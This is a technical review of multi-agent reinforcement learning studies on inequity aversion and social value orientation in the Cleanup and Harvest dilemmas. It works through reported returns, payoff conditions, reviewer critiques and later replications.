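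The paper presents these results as learning curves and doesn't give the final scores in its text. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which shares two authors with it, reports collective returns for the inequity-averse groups of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, but doesn't specify which mix of agents earned them. Its own A3C baselines reached 89 and 485. By these figures, inequity aversion roughly tripled the return in Cleanup and raised it by about half in Harvest, but the comparison is rough because the baselines come from separate runs with separately tuned settings.

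The same paper reports that in some Harvest runs one agent never learns to collect apples, and the group then does very well because four harvesters strip the trees more slowly than five. Both teams discarded these runs. This was sensible, since the high scores could otherwise be attributed to a social preference when they came from one agent's failure to learn. However, the Harvest curves therefore describe only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples. If heavy fining made some agents stop collecting apples altogether, those runs would have been excluded too.

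### Cleanup: guilt works, envy does not

In the groups with five guilty agents, two agents learned to consistently clean large amounts of waste without being programmed to divide the labour this way, and the group earned a large collective return.

The first cleaning has to happen by accident, while the agents are still trying out actions. Apples then grow, and an agent that eats a few gets ahead of the others and is penalized for its lead from that step on. Hughes and colleagues argue that the agent soon learns by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to shrink the penalty, because it grows apples for the others. They call guilt an "unambiguous" signal in this game because more cleaning always helps the agents that are behind.

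The leader can have a strong incentive to clean. If the reward traces last as long as Wang and colleagues' settings imply (a λ of about 0.985), the leader gains more from cleaning that lets each of the four others eat one more apple than from eating one apple of its own.

An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty faster by not eating than by cleaning, though. The penalty then stops growing, and the agent's lead fades as the traces decay. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned to do this when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Cleaning reduces the penalty only after the waste is gone, the apples have grown and somebody has eaten them. Guilt immediately makes free-riding less attractive by penalizing time in the orchard, but the agent still has to discover through exploration that time at the river earns more reward than idling.

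The split into cleaners and eaters also appears without guilt. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained Cleanup agents on their own reward plus a weighted share of everyone else's. Across all the settings searched, no group with a collective return above 20 had all five agents finish with a positive score.

Envious agents did no better in Cleanup than ordinary ones. Hughes and colleagues explain that envy can lead an agent to fine the agents that are eating, and that fines may push those agents to try new behaviour but don't make cleaning more attractive. A fined agent can learn to avoid the agent that fined it, or to stay out of the orchard, without ever learning to remove waste.

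The reward formula suggests a stronger reason for the failure. An agent that cleans while the others eat falls behind, and each apple another agent eats then adds a large envy penalty. If the others will reach the apples first, an envious agent is therefore better off leaving the river dirty so that no apples grow.

### Harvest: one envious agent polices four others

In Harvest, one envious agent among four ordinary ones was enough to produce a sustainable outcome. The ordinary agents were not rewarded for fairness, but they responded to the fines.

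When another agent eats quickly, its trace climbs above the envious agent's, and the envious agent starts receiving a penalty. The envious agent loses little by hitting it with the fining beam, and the hit erases its lead on the same step. The envious agent therefore learns to shoot whoever is ahead, and the others learn that eating fast near it is dangerous. An extra apple gives them 1 point and a hit takes away 50, so the apple isn't worth eating if it raises the chance of a hit by more than two percentage points.

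The enforcer's reward doesn't encourage it to conserve apples. When it trails the others, it gets far more reward from eating an apple than they do, because each apple also reduces its penalty for being behind. The gain must therefore come mostly from the agents it threatens holding back. A fined player can keep eating, so the apples last only if the players change how they harvest.

Hughes and colleagues overstate how well punishment is targeted when they say that it discourages over-consumption at precisely the correct time and place. Envy depends on income, which is only loosely related to damage. An agent that picks quickly in a dense patch, where apples soon grow back, may be well ahead and get fined, while an agent that has recently eaten little provokes no envy when it eats the last apple in a neighbourhood. A fine also temporarily protects its target from further fines. The target's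 trace stays negative for a long while, and during that time an envious agent with a positive trace has no reason to fine it again, whatever it eats. Fining probably works in Harvest because almost anything that reduces eating helps, even if it is badly targeted.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup but brought only a small improvement in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Harvest requires agents to hold back, whereas Cleanup requires them to act, and Hughes and colleagues regard guilt as a noisy guide to when an agent should hold back, because the right time depends on the exact arrangement of apples at that moment. In the two cases above, the agent in the dense patch is penalized for eating apples that it can take harmlessly, while the unlucky agent that strips a sparse patch is not penalized. Guilt does make an agent eat less when it is ahead, but five agents that overeat at the same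 rate are never ahead of one another, so they can destroy the orchard without any guilt penalty.

### Does inequity aversion help agents assign credit?

Free-riding rewards an agent immediately and does harm later. In *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) make this delay central to their explanation of why agents fail. They describe inequity aversion as an early warning system. A guilty agent is penalised as soon as it benefits from free-riding, and an envious neighbour is provoked at the same moment, so neither has to trace a ruined orchard back to an action taken hundreds of steps earlier.

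In one experiment, the agents kept the same inequity aversion but received the intrinsic penalty for unequal rewards some steps after the event. With this delay, guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest.

The result shows that the penalty has to come at the right time, which rules out the explanation that any extra penalty would have made the agents cooperate. But a delay also makes the penalty smaller, because agents discount later rewards. At a λ of about 0.985, an agent that leads all the others receives a guilt penalty of 1.44 for an extra apple. If the penalty comes 37 steps late, its discounted size drops below 1, the value of the apple. At that delay or longer, even an agent with perfect foresight would eat the apple, and its failure to cooperate would have nothing to do with credit assignment. A fairer comparison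 would enlarge the late penalty enough to cancel the discounting.

This objection is weak for the Harvest half of the test. At α = 5, envy is so strong that the relief from a well-aimed hit would outweigh the one point lost by firing, even if the relief came 100 steps late. The delayed agents would therefore still have benefited from fining leaders, but they failed to learn to do it effectively. This looks like a failure of credit assignment, although the link they missed was between their own shot and their own relief.

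The test doesn't show whether the agents with prompt penalties connected over-eating with the collapse of the orchard. They may have learned only that getting ahead brings an immediate penalty, or that fast eating gets them shot. Hughes and colleagues seem to accept this, since they write that inequity aversion "short-circuits" the need for long-term credit assignment. On that reading, the title of the companion paper is a little misleading, because inequity aversion gives agents a substitute for learning the long-term consequences of over-eating.

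Better credit assignment cannot be the full explanation. An ordinary agent that understood the consequences perfectly would still eat now, because an apple far in the future that any of the five agents may eat is worth too little to the one that held back. The aversions must also have changed which actions earn an agent the most reward, and the delay test cannot separate this effect from better credit assignment.

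### When does cooperation pay?

An appendix to the paper takes up the change in payoffs directly. It considers agents that either cooperate or defect, as in a Schelling diagram, and asks when guilt would make cooperating the better choice. (The appendix swaps the symbols α and β. Here β is the weight on guilt, as before.)

Suppose that a defector earns Δ more than a cooperator does, and that a share s of the other players cooperate. The defector is ahead of those players by Δ each and level with the other defectors, so its guilt comes to

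β × s × Δ.

By defecting it gains Δ and loses βsΔ. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when βs is greater than 1, or

s > 1/β.

For guilt to make cooperation worthwhile, the share of cooperators, s, must exceed 1/β, where β is the guilt weight. Since s cannot be more than 1, β must be more than 1, which violates Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is below 1. At the β of 0.05 that gave the best results, s would have to exceed 20. Taken at face value, the argument implies that guilt at this weight cannot make cooperation worthwhile in any group, yet five agents with guilt solved Cleanup.

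Reward traces can close the gap because they raise the effective weight to β/(1 − γ²λ), the discounted total worked out earlier. The result depends on λ, which the experimenter chooses, as in later papers that use the same reward, such as *Fairness over Equality* (2026).

| λ (with γ = 0.99) | Effective guilt weight at β = 0.05 | Share of others who must cooperate | Number needed among four others |
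|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.05 | above 20 | impossible |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | above 1.38 | impossible |
| 0.985 | 1.44 | above 0.69 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.51 | above 0.40 | 2 |

So the argument and the experiment are compatible only if the traces last long enough, which requires a λ above about 0.97. Above that threshold, the condition also explains why one guilty agent isn't enough. Ordinary agents always defect, so only guilty agents can cooperate. If k of the five agents are guilty, each of them sees at most k − 1 cooperators among the other four. At a λ of 0.985, at least four agents must be guilty before any of them can do better by cooperating, and a lone guilty agent has no cooperators to trigger its guilt penalty. Hughes and colleagues also found in training that guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it.

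The condition is stricter than a public-goods game requires. It treats a defector's lead over the cooperators as equal to what the defector would lose by cooperating, but the two can differ a lot. In the invented five-player game from the earlier Schelling diagram, defecting gains a player 2 points but puts it 6 points ahead of every cooperator. Guilt only has to outweigh the 2-point gain, so the required share of cooperators among the other players falls from 1/β to 1/(3β). At an effective weight of 1.44 that share is 0.23, so one cooperator among the other four is enough. The appendix's condition fits large groups better, because one player's choice there hardly changes anyone's score.

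The successful groups had two heavy cleaners and three agents that cleaned much less, which is harder to reconcile with the payoff argument. That argument has only two policies and makes cooperation more rewarding as others join in, which suggests that all the agents will end up cooperating or none will. It also doesn't explain why the two cleaners kept cleaning. Guilt applies only to an agent that is ahead, so a cleaner that has fallen behind the eaters incurs no guilt penalty, and every apple it could eat is worth a full point. The cleaners may have eaten enough between visits to the river to stay level, or each may have been needed, so that if it had left, the apples would have run out for everyone, including itself. The payoff argument does not distinguish these cases.

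Hughes and colleagues add that an agent has to learn how to defect and does so clumsily at first, so one that already cooperates competently loses some reward while it practises defecting. Guilt may then keep it cooperating merely by reducing the gain from defection, even if skilled defection would still be better than cooperation. A guilt weight below the threshold could therefore help, but only in a group that has somehow begun to cooperate.

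For envy, the argument runs through fines. Envious cooperators shoot defectors, which lowers the payoff for defecting. This needs an assumption that the guilt argument does not: defectors must receive most of the fines. If shots land on everyone equally, both payoffs fall by the same amount and defection stays just as tempting. Let h_d be the number of hits that a defector can expect in an episode and h_c the number for a cooperator. Fines make cooperation pay when

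50 × (h_d − h_c) > Δ.

If defection is worth 100 extra apples, a defector has to suffer more than two hits beyond what a cooperator suffers.

The assumption that fines fall on defectors is fairly plausible when one envious agent plays with four ordinary ones. The envious agent fines agents that are ahead, fast eaters are usually ahead, and the ordinary agents have no envy to make them fine it back. The assumption is less plausible in a group of five envious agents, because a fined agent has a strong motive to retaliate. If a cooperator fines a defector, the retaliatory fine falls on the cooperator.

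### The costs of cooperating this way

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that policing in Harvest was extremely wasteful. The averse groups ate many more apples than the baseline did, but they lost a huge part of the benefit to fines. If a group finishes an episode with a collective return of 750 after ten hits (an invented number) at 51 points each, it must have eaten 1,260 apples and lost two-fifths of their value. Counting only the apples eaten would therefore overstate how well these groups did. Hughes and colleagues compare the waste with laboratory experiments in which people also give up a lot of money to punish free-riders. This similarity makes the behaviour more recognisable as a model of people, but it doesn't make it a more attractive design for machines.

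Guilty agents avoid this loss in Cleanup, but they are easy to exploit. Among self-interested partners, a guilty agent holds back or goes to clean whenever it gets well ahead, while the partners eat whatever grows without penalty. This exploitation is limited because guilt stops once the agent is no longer ahead of anyone. It then behaves like an ordinary agent, whereas one that valued others' rewards unconditionally would keep giving.

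Another weakness that Hughes and colleagues name is that their agents judge by outcomes. A trace records what each agent has earned but not why. In a game with a lot of chance, a careful agent may get ahead through luck and be fined, while a reckless one may fall behind and avoid a fine. An agent that could predict a policy's results would not have to wait for the rewards, and would be less easily misled by them.

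### What the reviewers questioned

NeurIPS, which accepted Hughes and colleagues' paper, published three reviews of it. The first reviewer liked the paper but questioned its purpose. If a designer controls every agent, the reviewer asked, why not train them all on the joint reward? If the designer controls only some of them, guilt seems a bad idea because it makes them exploitable. And if the aim is to study how such preferences might evolve, the paper needs to show what each type of agent earns in a mixed group, since evolution would favour the types that earn more.

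The published version answers the first question in an appendix, with the objections to group rewards described earlier, and its discussion concedes the second point about exploitable agents. The third request was the most useful, but the main figures do not meet it. They show apples eaten, waste cleaned, equality and returns for the group as a whole, so a reader cannot tell whether the lone enforcer in Harvest ends up with more or less reward than the agents it polices. It might well end up with more, because it loses far less reward from a hit than the target does. If so, envy could spread through a population for reasons that have little to do with conserving apples.

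Another reviewer complained that the paper had no theoretical results and that the experiments looked like "cherry-picking", with success in selected games under selected settings. This reviewer raised the score after reading the team's reply and a new introduction, but was still puzzled that the team modelled payoffs in a Schelling diagram as a straight line in the number of cooperators. This was a reasonable concern, since Cleanup has a cut-off below which no apples grow. The condition s > 1/β still holds without straight lines, because its calculation uses only the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators.

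The criticism that the games were cherry-picked is harder to dismiss. The two games represent the two main categories of social dilemma, public goods and commons, which makes them a more defensible choice than most pairs would be. But guilt helped little in the commons game, and envy didn't help at all in the public goods game. A designer who wanted to use either one would have to know beforehand which kind of dilemma the agents would face.

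## Do mixed populations cooperate better than uniform ones?

Hughes and colleagues found that a group can benefit when only some of its agents have a social preference, as when one envious agent polices four ordinary ones in Harvest. McKee and colleagues compared populations in which every agent had the same social value orientation (SVO) with populations in which the agents' SVOs differed, measuring how much each population earned and how evenly the earnings were shared. The mixed populations did better on most measures. Variety may not have been the reason, though, because the most successful mixed populations had an average SVO of 75°, and McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population with that SVO.

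### Thirty agents, five at a time

Each episode used five agents drawn at random from a population of 30, and a hundred episodes ran in parallel. There are 142,506 possible groups of five, so an agent kept meeting new combinations of partners and couldn't rely on one particular neighbour to clean the river.

For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations: four with every agent at an SVO of 0° (selfish), four at 45° (prosocial) and four at 90° (altruistic). They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing each agent's angle from a normal distribution. They used five means (15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°) and four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°, with four populations for each combination. All the agents learned from the target-angle reward, which subtracts a penalty when the division of reward differs from the agent's preferred one.

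These mixes are fairly narrow. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about two-thirds of the agents have an SVO between 67.5° and 82.5°. The experiment therefore compares populations of identical agents with populations whose agents differ somewhat, and it hardly ever puts selfish agents and altruists together.

### What the populations earned

The table gives the average collective return and equality score at the end of training, with the standard deviation of the returns in brackets.

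| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
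| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1,938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

The returns look like totals over all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives incomes close to the medians that McKee and colleagues report. If so, agents in the 75° mixed populations averaged about 65 points per episode in Cleanup, compared with 19 for uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists averaged more, at about 52 points compared with 39.

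In both games the uniform altruists shared their returns very unevenly. Their equality score in HarvestPatch was 0.29, the lowest in that game by a wide margin. The 75° mixed populations gave up a quarter of the altruists' total there but scored 0.76 for equality. In Cleanup they beat the altruists on both counts. (The equality scores for Cleanup populations that earned almost nothing mean little, since fines can easily distort them.)

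Prosocial populations at 45° achieved nothing in Cleanup, whether their social value orientations were mixed or uniform. A preference for equal shares, like inequity aversion, gives no agent a reason to start cleaning.

### Why uniform altruists split into servers and collectors

McKee and colleagues found that most agents in the altruistic populations supported the others and earned little, while a few collected the apples. All 30 agents had the same preference, so differences in preference can't explain this split.

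Two agents that each care only about what the other earns would both rather do the chore and leave the apples to their partner. If both do it, nobody eats, and neither gets what it wants. The pair does better if one of them eats, but neither has more reason than the other to do so. McKee and colleagues note that Kelley and Thibaut had seen the same problem in two-player games: when one person acts to maximise the other's outcome, the other often does better by pursuing their own outcome than by being equally selfless.

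The target-angle reward makes such a split hard to undo once it has begun. Suppose one agent in a group of five altruists eats an apple every ten steps and the other four eat nothing. The collector's observed angle is 0°, as far as possible from its target of 90°, so another apple can't increase its penalty and is worth a full point to it. Each of the four servers has an observed angle of exactly 90° and no penalty. If a server eats one apple, it gains 1 point, but its angle drops to 45° and recovers only as the apple fades from its reward trace. With traces as long as those in Wang and colleagues' settings, the discounted penalties add up to about 5 points in HarvestPatch and 2.6 in Cleanup, so the server is better off leaving the apple alone.

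McKee and colleagues compare these servers to the lazy agents in team games. The servers do useful work, though, since someone has to clean the river or spare the last apples. The problem is that they play the same role whoever their partners are.

By a rough calculation, the equality score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch is what a population would get if nine of its 30 agents (the collectors) shared all the reward equally and the other 21 got nothing. If groups of five were drawn at random from this population, about one in seven would contain no collectors, and their apples would go to waste. About as many would contain three or more collectors, who might strip the patches.

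In a mixed population, the agents' preferences can determine which agent takes which role, because agents with a lower SVO accept a larger share more readily than those with a higher SVO, who are more content to go without. McKee and colleagues argue that this is how mixed populations avoid the altruists' problem.

### The comparison of medians

Because totals hide such a split, McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. For each game, they pooled all the uniform populations and compared them with all the mixed ones.

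| | Uniform (12 populations) | Mixed (80 populations) | Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 15.8 | 27.8 | t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001 |
| Cleanup | 4.2 | 14.4 | t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020 |

Welch's t-test is used to judge whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, without assuming that the two groups have equal variance. Both differences are significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

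In HarvestPatch, agents within the uniform selfish and uniform prosocial populations earned such similar rewards that each population's median must be close to its average, about 20 for the selfish agents and 22 for the prosocial ones. The medians of the three types average 15.8, so the median altruist must have earned only about 6 points per episode, although altruists earned 52 on average.

### What agents with a higher SVO did

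To see how the preferences affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues took one mixed population from each game and recorded 100 episodes. They picked the two at random from successful populations, both with a mean SVO of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They then fitted regressions that predict each behaviour from an agent's SVO. The last column of the table multiplies the estimate by 15, the difference in degrees between agents one standard deviation below and above the mean. This assumes that the regressions measure SVO in degrees.

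| Behaviour | Estimate | p | Effect of 15° more SVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward angle, HarvestPatch | 1.51 | < 0.001 | 23° higher |
| Observed reward angle, Cleanup | 2.08 | < 0.001 | 31° higher |
| Sparing endangered apples (score from 0 to 1) | 0.0065 | 0.006 | 0.10 higher |
| Distance kept from other agents, HarvestPatch | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.08 higher |
| Waste cleaned per episode | 1.68 | 0.001 | 25 more |
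| Apples in view when leaving to clean | 0.028 | < 0.001 | 0.4 more |

An agent scores 1 for sparing apples if it never eats the last apple in a patch, or does so only on the final step. The earlier in the episode it destroys a patch, the lower its score. Distance between agents matters in HarvestPatch because several agents picking in one patch can exhaust it quickly, so a group that spreads out can harvest for longer.

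The last row of the table measures how early agents go to clean the river. A group that waits until the orchard is bare goes without food while the river recovers. Agents with a higher SVO left for the river when more apples were still in view, and this held when McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went there.

The effects vary a lot in size. Cleaning up twenty-five extra units of waste per episode is a substantial contribution. But if distance is measured in grid squares, the difference in spacing is less than a tenth of a square, which seems too small to save many patches.

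Differences in reward angle that look small can correspond to large differences in reward. If two Cleanup agents have observed angles 31° apart, equally far on either side of 45°, the one with the lower SVO earns about 1.8 times its partners' average reward, and the other earns about 0.6 times its partners' average. This supports the idea that agents' preferences determine which of them collect more and which do more work for the group.

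McKee and colleagues also observed that the agents' actual angles fell short of their targets, and concluded that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their SVO would suggest. But arithmetic alone could explain the shortfall. An agent reaches 75° only if its partners earn on average almost four times as much as it does. The members of a group can't all earn less than their partners' average, and if they all behave alike, they all end up at 45°.

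Because the program assigned the SVO values at random before training, the link between SVO and behaviour is probably causal, at least in these two populations. But this link only shows that agents within a mixed population follow their own rewards. A uniform population at 75° might clean as much in total as a mixed one.

### Was it the variety?

The uniform and mixed pools both have an average SVO of 45°, but their angles are distributed differently. A third of the uniform populations are at 0° and a third at 90°, while the mixed populations have means spaced evenly from 15° to 75°. Where performance depends strongly on the angle, these distributions can produce different medians even if variety within a population has no effect.

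In Cleanup, the answer depends strongly on the social-value-orientation angle. The 16 mixed populations at 75° earned 86% of the total reward for all 80 mixed populations. Those at 45° and below earned almost nothing, despite their variety. If McKee and colleagues had tested no angles above 45°, the mixed populations would have earned far less than the uniform altruistic ones.

Uniform and mixed populations with the same mean can be compared only at 45°. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9. With 16 populations in one group and four in the other, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. In Cleanup, the mixed populations earned 6.3 and the uniform ones 1.1. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it amounts to less than a fifth of an apple per agent per episode.

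These comparisons don't refute the claim that variety helps. In Cleanup, almost no agents clean at 45°, so variety had little chance to make a difference. The claim is about populations prosocial enough to cooperate at all, and for those there is no uniform control.

The missing 75° control matters because lowering the target from 90° to 75° changes an agent's incentives even if all its partners have the same target. In the earlier example, one agent eats every ten steps and four go without. A 90° agent that earns nothing is exactly on target, and eating one apple leads to about 5 points of later penalties in HarvestPatch. A 75° agent that earns nothing is 15° off target, so with the same traces, eating an apple reduces its later penalties by about 0.9 points, and it also earns the point for the apple. A population of identical 75° agents would therefore have much less reason to split into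 servers and collectors, and might do as well as the mixed populations or better.

McKee and colleagues chose the weight w for each game by trying several values on uniform populations of 20 altruists and keeping the one with the highest collective return. This should have favoured the uniform altruists, which makes the mixed populations' large lead in Cleanup more impressive. But the same weight may have suited the uniform 45° populations badly, and tuning for collective return could have selected a weight at which altruists earn a high total return but divide it unevenly.

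The paper's best evidence that variety helps comes from comparing mixed populations with one another, because their mean and spread of SVO varied separately. McKee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts median return from both. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread helped more when the mean was high (β = 0.025, p = 0.030). If the model's angles are in degrees, going from the narrowest spread to the widest added about four more points to the median return at a mean of 75° than at 45°, which is modest compared with the effect of the mean. In Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their greatest success, the interaction between mean and spread was not significant (p = 0.30).

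### What a clean test would need

The obvious addition is uniform populations at 15°, 30°, 60° and 75°, with more at 45°. Sixteen at each of the five angles would match the mixed populations one for one and raise the total for each game from 92 populations to 168. Each uniform population would in effect be a mixed one with zero spread, so researchers could directly observe the effect of increasing the spread from zero. They would also have to choose w separately for each kind of population, or report results over a range of weights.

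Even if a mixed population cooperates better than a uniform one with the same mean SVO, it may not do better than every uniform population. Suppose that a Cleanup group needs only one or two very prosocial agents to keep the river clean. A population with a mean of 60° and a wide spread would include some agents near 80°, so it would cooperate better than a uniform 60° population because of its spread. But a designer might get the same result by giving every agent an SVO of 80°.

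Anyone deciding whether to build a mixed population should compare the best mix with the best uniform population, after searching equally thoroughly for each. McKee and colleagues searched 20 combinations of mean and spread for the mixed populations but only three angles for the uniform ones. Their best Cleanup mix earned more than three times as much as their best uniform population, but the uneven search could account for part of the difference.

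### What later studies of mixed populations found

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained uniform and mixed SVO populations of four agents each. They measured how differently the agents in a population behave, defined roughly as the chance that two agents drawn at random would choose different actions in the same situation. Social preferences were effective at increasing this variety. Across four games, including HarvestPatch, a cooking game and a team contest, training with more varied partners improved performance in some cases but not all. The SVO populations served as a baseline for the measure of variety, so the experiment was not designed to settle whether a mix of preferences makes a group more cooperative.

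Pairs of agents make a matched comparison much easier, because a researcher can test each type with its own kind and with every other kind. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for six types in three repeated two-player games. A *selfish* agent learned from the game's payoffs. The others learned only from a moral reward:

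- A *utilitarian* agent received the sum of both players' payoffs.
- A *deontological* agent, which follows a rule of conduct, lost 5 points if it defected against a partner that had cooperated on the previous move.
- A *kindness* agent gained 5 points whenever it cooperated.
- An *equality* agent received more the closer the two payoffs were.
- A *mixed-virtue* agent combined the rewards for kindness and equality.

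The pairs behaved as follows after 10,000 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, across 100 runs. "Cooperative type" means any of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents.

| Pair | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Two cooperative types, same or different | Both cooperate in every run |
| Equality agent with a cooperative type | Both cooperate in 80–85% of runs; the equality agent exploits its partner in the rest |
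| Two equality agents | Both defect in half the runs |
| Selfish agent with a cooperative type | The selfish agent exploits its partner in every run |
| Selfish agent with an equality agent | Both defect in every run |

Pairing an equality agent with a utilitarian produced more cooperation than pairing two equality agents but less than pairing two utilitarians, so variety itself added nothing. Pairs of two different cooperative types did as well as pairs of the same type, but those uniform pairs already cooperated as much as possible. The equality agents' poor results fit the weakness of fairness rewards described earlier, since mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. The results were also partly due to short training, because the equality agents slowly learned to cooperate in longer runs.

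These games have only two players and two actions, so they leave out the situation in which McKee and colleagues expected variety to help, where agents have to divide up a task. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), a larger experiment by the same team, comes closer. In it, 16 agents choose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing what each possible partner did last time. There are nine types of agent: one selfish type, four prosocial types and their four antisocial opposites, such as an agent that gains whenever it defects. Each population has eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

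The level of cooperation depended heavily on which type of agent was in the majority. When most agents were utilitarian or kindness agents, about 70% of the players were cooperating by the end. Cooperation was lowest when most agents tried to minimise the total payoff.

Populations with a majority of deontological agents reached only about 60% cooperation, although the deontological agents themselves learned to cooperate almost always. Their reward penalised defecting against a cooperator, and they could avoid this most reliably by choosing partners who defect. They therefore sought out the most aggressive players, who exploited them repeatedly, and they earned the lowest game payoffs of any type. A uniform population of deontological agents would have no such players to choose.

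However, all nine populations were mixed, so Tennant and colleagues could compare different majorities but could not measure the effect of variety itself. Comparison with an earlier study only hints that variety may reduce cooperation, because the two set-ups were similar but not identical. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found in 2020 that purely selfish agents can learn to cooperate when they choose their own partners, because everyone prefers to play with cooperators. In Tennant and colleagues' mixed populations, some players preferred other kinds of partner, and selfish agents mostly learned to defect. The exception was the population with an equality majority, where the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time.

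In a mixed group, some agents can bear more of the burden of cooperation than others. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) places agents on a network in versions of Harvest and Cleanup and makes them care about their neighbours to different degrees. The most caring agents acted most prosocially, and in most networks at least one of the agents with the most connections earned the least. The most self-interested agents took too many apples in Harvest and left the cleaning to others in Cleanup. In McKee and colleagues' regressions, agents with a higher SVO likewise did more of the work and received a smaller share.

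Whether one cooperative member is enough seems to depend on the kind of dilemma. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues also ran a mixed team of five different large language models. In the Cleanup variant, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing, though this lowered its own return. In the Harvest variant, one cooperative agent couldn't prevent the others from exhausting the orchard. One agent can clean a river for everybody, but the others can still eat any apples it leaves unpicked. Hughes and colleagues' lone envious agent did protect the orchard, by fining its neighbours. The language models differ in ability and many other ways besides their social preferences, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing preferences.

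The clearest demonstration that variety can matter by itself comes from differences in learning speed, not preferences. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), every agent is selfish and short-sighted, and the populations differ only in how fast their members learn. Pairs of such learners normally end up defecting against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but a population with varied learning rates can arrive at a generous form of tit-for-tat, in which agents return cooperation and sometimes forgive a defection. Since the agents remain selfish, more prosocial preferences can't explain this result. However, these agents calculate exactly how a change in strategy would affect their payoff against the whole population, and it is unknown whether agents that meet only a sample of opponents would reach the same result.

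## Do the benefits appear in later experiments?

Other teams have since trained inequity-averse and SVO agents, usually as baselines for their own methods. In Cleanup, inequity aversion again raised returns in groups of three and five, but helped little in groups of two or seven. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents did worse than self-interested ones in both later comparisons. Strongly prosocial SVO agents earned high returns in most of the games tested, although the returns could be very unequal.

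### Pairs of agents

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents with A2C, a close relative of the algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used. (The manuscript carries a 2022 conference notice but went online in July 2026.) They ran Cleanup ten times for each type of agent, with 50,000 episodes per run. They also ran a hard setting, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

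| Agents' reward | Both clean, hard setting | Both clean, normal setting | Return per episode | Equality | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 120 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 180 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Wei and colleagues' combined reward | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 310 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

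The last two columns range from 0, when one agent has everything or does all the cleaning, to 1, when the two agents are equal. The last three columns probably describe the hard setting, because average evenness is unlikely to reach 0.74 if the agents shared the cleaning in only six of ten runs.

Inequity aversion made the pairs more equal but not much more productive. Inequity-averse pairs scored 20 points more than self-interested pairs, a small difference compared with the variation between runs, and they cleaned no more. Wei and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion mainly made the free-rider leave some apples for its partner.

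Self-interested pairs behaved differently from the self-interested groups of five in earlier experiments. In every run, one agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples, so inequity aversion wasn't needed to get the cleaning started. The equality score of 0.34 means the poorer agent got only about a sixth of the pair's return. The cleaner may have kept going because its partner never cleaned, so no apples would have grown if it had stopped.

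In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned 430 points per episode and the self-interested pair earned 490. Each method was run with only one random seed, so the difference could be due to chance. The self-interested pair also had an equality score of 0.99, so there was almost no inequality for inequity aversion to reduce.

The inequity-averse baseline may not have been a faithful reimplementation of the original. Wei and colleagues don't report its guilt and envy weights, and they say its penalty compares rewards at the previous time step. If they compared single steps instead of reward traces, the penalty would have missed most of the inequality that builds up over an episode.

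### A reward that combines altruism and fairness

Wei and colleagues' own reward draws on a formula from economics called the *constant elasticity of substitution* utility. For two agents with positive returns, it is

u = [ αR_self^ρ + (1 − α)R_other^ρ ]^(1/ρ).

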